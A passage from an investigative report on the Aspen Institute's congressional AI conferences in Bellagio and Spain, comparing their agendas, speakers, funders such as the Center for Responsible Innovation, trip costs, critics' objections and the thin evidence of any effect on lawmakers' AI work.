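The draft agenda scheduled a Friday morning session on keeping children safe "in an AI-enabled world", with no speakers yet. The later agenda replaces it with a roundtable on China, a subject the draft had covered with a talk by Kitchen alone. Aspen may not have found speakers, or it may have decided that China mattered more. Child safety had been marginal in 2024 too, when the rapporteurs' recommended readings included an article about a Senate hearing on it, according to the Aspen Institute's report.

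The later agenda also omits a talk on the future of work. The draft lists the speaker as "Ethan Mallick", presumably Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI in the workplace. In the later agenda, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University has the evening slot, with a talk titled "AI Governance, Risk, and the American Workforce".

Sarah Heck of Anthropic and Ann O'Leary of OpenAI appear in both versions of the agenda. At first they were to discuss the race for energy, computing power and talent. In the later version their session is called "View from the AI Labs: National Security, Infrastructure, and Beyond", and its description includes security threats, cooperation with government and the "hard tradeoffs" in building the most advanced models. The session gave lawmakers a chance to question two competitors side by side, but both speakers were responsible for their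 companies' dealings with governments, and no independent expert was on the panel.

### The sessions in Bellagio

The week began with "AI State of the Union", a conversation between Dhar and Schiller. Schiller was also due to brief members at 11 that morning, but at most six of the eleven could have heard the briefing, because four were due to land in Milan at 10:45 and Estes at 1:20 p.m.

Krebs returned on Wednesday for the roundtable on cybersecurity, with Despina Spanou of the European Commission. After Heck and O'Leary's session, Carson interviewed Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation about AI and national security. Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, while Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs a group that campaigns for stronger rules on AI.

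The speakers on warfare were General Timothy Haugh, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, and Joel Predd of the research organization RAND. The session description covered autonomous weapons, intelligence analysis and the race to bring AI into every part of the military. Predd, a late addition, had written with a colleague in 2025 about the national security problems that could be created by artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

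Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation and Peter Munford of Vantix Partners then held a session on "reality distortion", including AI-generated material in news feeds and unreliable answers from chatbots. In 2024 the program had treated false content mainly as a threat to elections. The 2026 title refers to "security risks", and the description doesn't mention elections, though the midterms were seven months away.

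Hadfield's evening talk was the only session with governance in its title. She is known for proposing a market in regulation, an idea she first published with Jack Clark in 2019. The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to hire one of them. This would help with the lack of institutions to audit AI models, a problem scholars had raised in Bellagio in 2024. But regulators competing for customers may do so by being lenient, so the government would have to watch them closely. It isn't publicly known whether Hadfield presented the proposal to the members.

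The last roundtable, "The China Paradox", was more skeptical than the session in Spain. Aspen asked where China was ahead and where people were exaggerating its progress. Kitchen shared the panel with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, who has criticized talk of a race between the United States and China. Neither this roundtable nor the one in Málaga had a speaker from a Chinese institution.

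### Three agendas compared

Each conference had five roundtables. None of the titles in 2024 included the word "security" or "cybersecurity", but two did in 2025 and four did in 2026, all except the roundtable on China.

| Subject | Bellagio 2024 | Spain 2025 | Bellagio 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics of AI | Roundtable | None | None |
| China and geopolitics | Roundtable | Roundtable and opening talk | Roundtable |
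| Cybersecurity | None | Roundtable and site visit | Roundtable |
| Warfare | None | Roundtable | Roundtable |
| AI labs' view of security | None | None | Roundtable |
| Computing power and energy | None | Roundtable | None |
| Jobs | Roundtable | Roundtable | Part of an evening talk |
| False content | Roundtable, on elections | One question | Roundtable |
| Health | Evening talk and part of a roundtable | Lunch talk | None |
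| Education and climate | Part of a roundtable | None | None |

The practical benefits of AI lost more time on the agenda than any other topic. In 2024 members heard about AI in tutoring, hospitals and farming. In Spain the only such session was a lunch talk on global health by Mark Dybul of Georgetown University, and in 2026 there was none. This may partly reflect what members wanted, since by then they could try the tools themselves. But a member who attended only in 2026 would have heard far more about AI as a weapon or a strategic asset than about how constituents might use it.

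The leading AI labs had one speaker in 2024 (Anna Makanju of OpenAI), three in 2025 (Clark, Larter and Krier) and two in 2026 (Heck and O'Leary). All six worked on policy, and Clark led that work at Anthropic. None had a job training or testing models, so members with technical questions had to rely on other guests or secondhand answers.

Dhar, Kitchen and Schiller spoke at all three conferences. Carson attended Bellagio in 2024 as a foundation representative, Spain in 2025 as a speaker and Bellagio in 2026 as an interviewer. Turnover was higher among the legislators. Of the eleven in the 2026 travel table, only Cammack had attended in 2024. Michael Guest and Glenn Ivey, who had also attended in 2024, were on the Ethics Committee when it approved the later trips, and Guest was its chairman. There is no sign of another AI conference between April and early December 2026.

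No roundtable in any of the three years was mainly about the danger of people losing control of advanced AI. In 2024 Darío Gil of IBM was to explain, among other things, how to align models with human values. None of the 23 questions in Spain was about alignment or loss of control, and the closest were about autonomous weapons and arms races. Clark's talk on the software singularity probably came closer, but it was an hour before dinner with no other speaker.

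The 2026 guest list included more people who could have discussed the subject, but Aspen put Ó hÉigeartaigh on the panel about China and Predd on the panel about warfare. Members could still raise it with them in private, although the agenda lists neither man among the scholars for the individual discussions, which were scheduled for two hours on Wednesday and four on Thursday.

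## Who pays for the conferences, and what critics and participants say

The Aspen Institute says that "established philanthropic foundations" pay for the whole Congressional Program and that the program takes no money from governments, companies or special interests. The House filings for the three AI conferences list two outside organizations that helped pay, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Center for Responsible Innovation. Rockefeller clearly fits the policy, but it is less clear whether the center does.

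The Rockefeller Foundation supported both conferences in Bellagio, which were held at the lakeside estate it owns there. For the 2026 conference, Aspen told the House Committee on Ethics that the foundation gave a grant and arranged the use of the space but did not run the conference or choose the members. The foundation's role is easy to miss in the public filings because the expense form Dent signed after Representative Kat Cammack's trip lists only Aspen as paying or contributing in kind. Rockefeller appears only in the forms that follow it.

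### The Center for Responsible Innovation

The center gave a grant for the 2025 conference in Spain. Its president, Brad Carson, spoke on the energy panel there and was scheduled to close the week with his own policy recommendations. In the papers for Jim McGovern's trip, Aspen told the House Committee on Ethics that the center had no role in organizing or conducting the conference. Aspen used almost the same words about Rockefeller on a committee form for another 2025 trip, so the wording is standard. The statement may well be accurate, but a funder can benefit from giving the closing talk even if it had no part in organizing the conference.

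A copy of the center's 2024 tax return on Siviq, a website that publishes data on nonprofits, shows that the center started that year, had no employees and made one grant, of $935,000, to the Aspen Institute for "general support". The grant was 98 percent of its spending. The return does not name the Congressional Program, but the center wrote that it had reviewed the proposal and attended the events the money paid for. The center had $500,000 in unpaid bills at the end of the year, nearly all of which must have been part of the grant, because it had spent only $19,332 on everything else.

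Most of the center's own money seems to come from philanthropy concerned with AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes a grant of $3 million over two years, made under its work on the potential risks of advanced AI. If the center counted the whole grant in 2024, the grant made up about two-thirds of that year's revenue of $4.6 million. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

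The Center for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* calls Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) the center's "sister organization". The two are separate legal entities and may share resources. The center is a charity that does research and education, while ARI lobbies for specific bills. Carson is president of both, and Eric Gastfriend is their executive director. ARI's tax return, also on Siviq, shows that ARI owed the center $110,283.

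Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action, Carson and Gastfriend among its supporters. Neither group takes money from companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses in an October 2024 filing. Its political action committee, ARI PAC (2026), filed a report before New York's June 2026 primary.

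In Washington, charities commonly pay for congressional travel while related groups lobby. The American Israel Education Foundation, the charitable arm of the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC, paid for 173 trips by House members and staff in the 2023–2024 Congress, according to Sludge's *How Lobbyists Wine and Dine Members of Congress Despite Gift Ban* (2024). The Spanish trip was different because Aspen ran it, chose the guests and invited speakers with other views, including two from Google DeepMind.

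The House rules evidently allowed the grant, and the Ethics Committee's approval letters name the center as a sponsor. It is less clear whether the grant met Aspen's own policy. A charity in its second year, with a single grant, would not ordinarily be called an established foundation. The center had no commercial stake in AI, but it wanted particular policies. Founders Pledge's *Center for Responsible Innovation*, a charity evaluator's recommendation to donors, praises its work getting policy ideas adopted and credits the two groups with organizing letters to Congress about funding for AI safety work at NIST. An AI company that opposed those policies could reasonably call the center a special interest.

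The 2026 agenda listed Carson under ARI, the lobbying group, instead of the center. The filings do not show either group paying for that conference. Aspen promised in its invitation that no lobbyists would take part. Carson's presence did not necessarily break that promise, since the president of a group that lobbies may not be a registered lobbyist, but members still heard from the head of an organization that wanted their votes.

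### What a trip costs

Cammack's trip to Bellagio in 2026 cost $7,719: $5,816 for transport, $1,324 for four nights' lodging, $468 for meals and $111 for the meeting room. Her husband's trip cost $6,395, less than hers only because they shared a room. Aspen pays for business-class flights, and transport made up 82 percent of the couple's total. The couple paid for the three extra days they spent in Italy beforehand.

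LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional records, has published the costs of at least four of the 2024 trips, in entries such as *Rep. Guy Lorin Reschenthaler trip to Bellagio, Italy on Apr. 1, 2024* (2024). The costs range from $13,428 for Jim Himes and his wife to $16,750 for Linda Sánchez and a companion.

| Member, with companion | Conference | Transport for two | Everything else | Total |
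|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kat Cammack | Bellagio 2026 | $11,632 | $2,482 | $14,114 |
| Jim Himes | Bellagio 2024 | $9,600 | $3,828 | $13,428 |
| Guy Reschenthaler | Bellagio 2024 | $10,426 | $3,828 | $14,254 |
| Don Beyer | Bellagio 2024 | $12,550 | $3,828 | $16,378 |
| Linda Sánchez | Bellagio 2024 | $12,922 | $3,828 | $16,750 |

The 2024 trips differed only in the cost of transport. The other costs were lower in 2026 mainly because Aspen charged $111 a person for the meeting room, compared with $700 for meeting space, audiovisual equipment and conference services in 2024.

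If these four trips were typical, the 2024 Bellagio conference cost about $300,000 for the 22 legislators and 18 spouses who went, not counting the scholars. The center's $935,000 grant would pay for about three conferences of that size, so Aspen may have used some of it for other events.

### The Free Beacon's case against the 2024 conference

The most detailed criticism came from the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, in May 2024. Its article *How the Aspen Institute Helps Deep-Pocketed Donors Influence Congress* found that seven companies had speakers at the AI conference and that five of them had given the Aspen Institute at least $485,000 since 2021. Microsoft gave at least $200,000 of this, and Autodesk, PepsiCo, IBM and the Emerson Collective gave the rest. The site saw this as a possible breach of Aspen's conflict-of-interest policy.

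Jon Purves, an Aspen spokesman, replied that the program chooses participants for their expertise and interest in the subject and never asked funders whom to invite or what to put on the agenda. He also said that foundations and nonprofits, not private companies, pay for the trips.

The site, which calls Aspen a "liberal think tank", was careless with some of its figures. It counted 20 members of Congress, but Aspen's conference report lists 22. It put the cost at around $13,000 per person, which is closer to the price for a couple. Its list of donors is more reliable, and Purves did not dispute it in the remarks the site published.

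Aspen defends itself by distinguishing the institute from the program. The donations went to the institute, which has an annual budget of about $190 million, and nothing in the article shows that any of the money paid for Bellagio. Two of the seven companies, OpenAI and the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, were not among the five donors, so companies did not have to donate to speak. The organizers of a conference on AI would have wanted someone from Microsoft or IBM anyway.

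But the program is a department of the institute, not a separate organization, and the House forms list the primary sponsor as "The Aspen Institute, Inc. (Congressional Program)". The forms cover only money meant for the trip, so companies can give to the institute for other purposes without appearing in the filing. Miranda Perry Fleischer, a University of San Diego professor who studies nonprofits, told the site that Aspen should disclose when a speaker's employer is a donor. Doing so would take little effort and would matter more than usual here, because the off-the-record rule already makes it hard to connect an argument with the speaker's employer.

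The article includes a stronger example from outside AI. A foundation linked to Bill Gates's clean energy venture Breakthrough Energy funded the program's 2023 conference in Norway, and Breakthrough's senior director of policy spoke there. As with Carson in Spain, the organization behind the conference had a speaker. Purves's assurance about funders came a year before the Spanish conference. Even if it held there too, Aspen chose to have one of its funders speak last.

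### The objection to free travel

In June 2025, *A Real Trip*, a newsletter from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, reported that about 50 lawmakers had gone on the Bellagio trips since 2023, at $10,000 to $20,000 per couple. They had studied food insecurity, climate change and energy as well as AI. The newsletter asked why Aspen should fly American lawmakers to Italy to meet mostly American energy advocates, whom they could see in Washington.

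The question also applies to the AI conferences in Bellagio. Only one of the 12 speakers in 2024 (Eva Maydell) and two of the 15 in 2026 (Despina Spanou and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh) clearly came from European institutions. On the House form for the 2026 conference, Aspen said it chose the location for its security, technology and meeting space, all of which are available in the United States.

Representative Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican, told NOTUS that the trips were one of the few chances to work with colleagues from the other party. He was talking about an energy conference, but he later signed up for the AI conference in 2026. Representative Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, called his trip "very bipartisan" and "very beneficial", according to AlterNet's *Lawmakers from both parties keep visiting a lavish villa in Italy*. He also described a boat ride to a restaurant and his wife's cooking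 class. Aspen's invitations rule out paying for recreation, and NOTUS did not report who paid for the class.

Dent defended the program by saying that it uses no taxpayer funds, involves no lobbyists, and brings members together in a "bitterly partisan and tribal political environment", according to Raw Story's *'Very valuable': Lawmakers defend odd all-expenses paid trips to Italian villa*. The claim about taxpayer funds again depends on separating the program from the institute. OpenTheBooks' *Congressional Third Party Paid Travel* (2022) found that five nonprofits that sponsor trips, including the Aspen Institute, together received $63 million in federal grants and contracts from 2017 to 2021. That does not show that public money paid for any trip.

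Ethics groups object to privately paid travel in general. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a government accountability group, told Newsday that free trips for lawmakers and their spouses are "a very effective influence-peddling tool", though he was talking about lobbyists and wealthy special interests, not Aspen. Travel for relatives is a particular concern because a companion's seat can cost thousands of dollars and has little to do with official business. ABC News' *When House members travel the globe on private dime* reported that sponsors including Aspen had spent almost $90,000 on 15 trips for the wife of Doug Lamborn, a Colorado Republican. Rick Larsen, who was in Bellagio in 2024, said in the same story that he travels only when the subject is relevant to his work and the Ethics Committee approves.

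Aspen compares well with some other sponsors. In June 2026 Sludge reported on a trip to Austin where a dozen congressional aides, some working on AI legislation, met executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Aspen's conferences bar lobbyists and include critics of the industry. In its *CLC Letter to House Ethics Committee re Travel Gift Enforcement* (2023), the Campaign Legal Center checked House trips for late forms and missing invitation lists or agendas, and found none of these faults in an Italian trip sponsored by Aspen and Rockefeller.

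### Is there evidence of an effect?

Legislators have said little in public about what they learned. Cammack wrote on her 2026 form that the meetings had "expanded her knowledge on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence". She did not mention any idea she had picked up or any bill she now supported. The 2024 entries for Beyer, Himes, Reschenthaler and Sánchez describe the purpose of the trip in the same two sentences, so somebody probably gave them the text.

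Members' later work on AI is better documented, but the most active members had started before they went. Beyer and Ted Lieu had both introduced AI bills before the first Bellagio conference, and Lieu was already leading the House AI Task Force with Jay Obernolte. Both have since introduced new versions of their bills, which shows persistence but isn't evidence that the trip to Italy influenced them.

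Obernolte was not in Bellagio in 2024, and the first AI conference he is known to have signed up for was in April 2026. By then he had led the task force and introduced the Create AI Act with Beyer. Only his draft of a broad federal AI law came later, and he had probably begun it before the trip.

The conferences could more plausibly have influenced policy through the task force. Six of its 24 members were in Bellagio in 2024, according to the Free Beacon. Its final report, published that December, recommended relying mainly on existing regulators for each sector, which was close to what several scholars had argued there. But the other 18 members, including Obernolte, had not attended, and the idea was already common in Washington.

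Aspen also hopes that members will form friendships that lead to bipartisan bills, but Beyer's recent AI bills are not evidence of this. His Republican partners on three of them, Obernolte, Mike Lawler and Zach Nunn, were not in Bellagio with him. Obernolte's Democratic partner on the 2026 draft, Lori Trahan, was not in Bellagio in 2024 and is not on the House invitation lists for 2025 or 2026. These members could have met at one of the program's breakfasts or at a conference on another subject, but there is no public evidence that they did.

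Congress has not passed a broad AI law since the conferences began. In September 2026 some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until the House had acted on AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Later that month Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The lack of a law is weak evidence against the program, because party leaders decide which bills reach a vote. The program may also have led members to ask better questions at hearings or drop bad ideas, which would be hard to detect.

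The main difficulty in judging whether the conferences changed members' work is selection. Aspen told the House that it invited members for their "subject matter interest and expertise", so attendees would probably have done more on AI than their colleagues anyway. Comparing their later work with that of members on Aspen's waiting list, who also wanted to go, would remove much of the bias, although the numbers would be small. Aspen does not appear to have published the list or made such a comparison.
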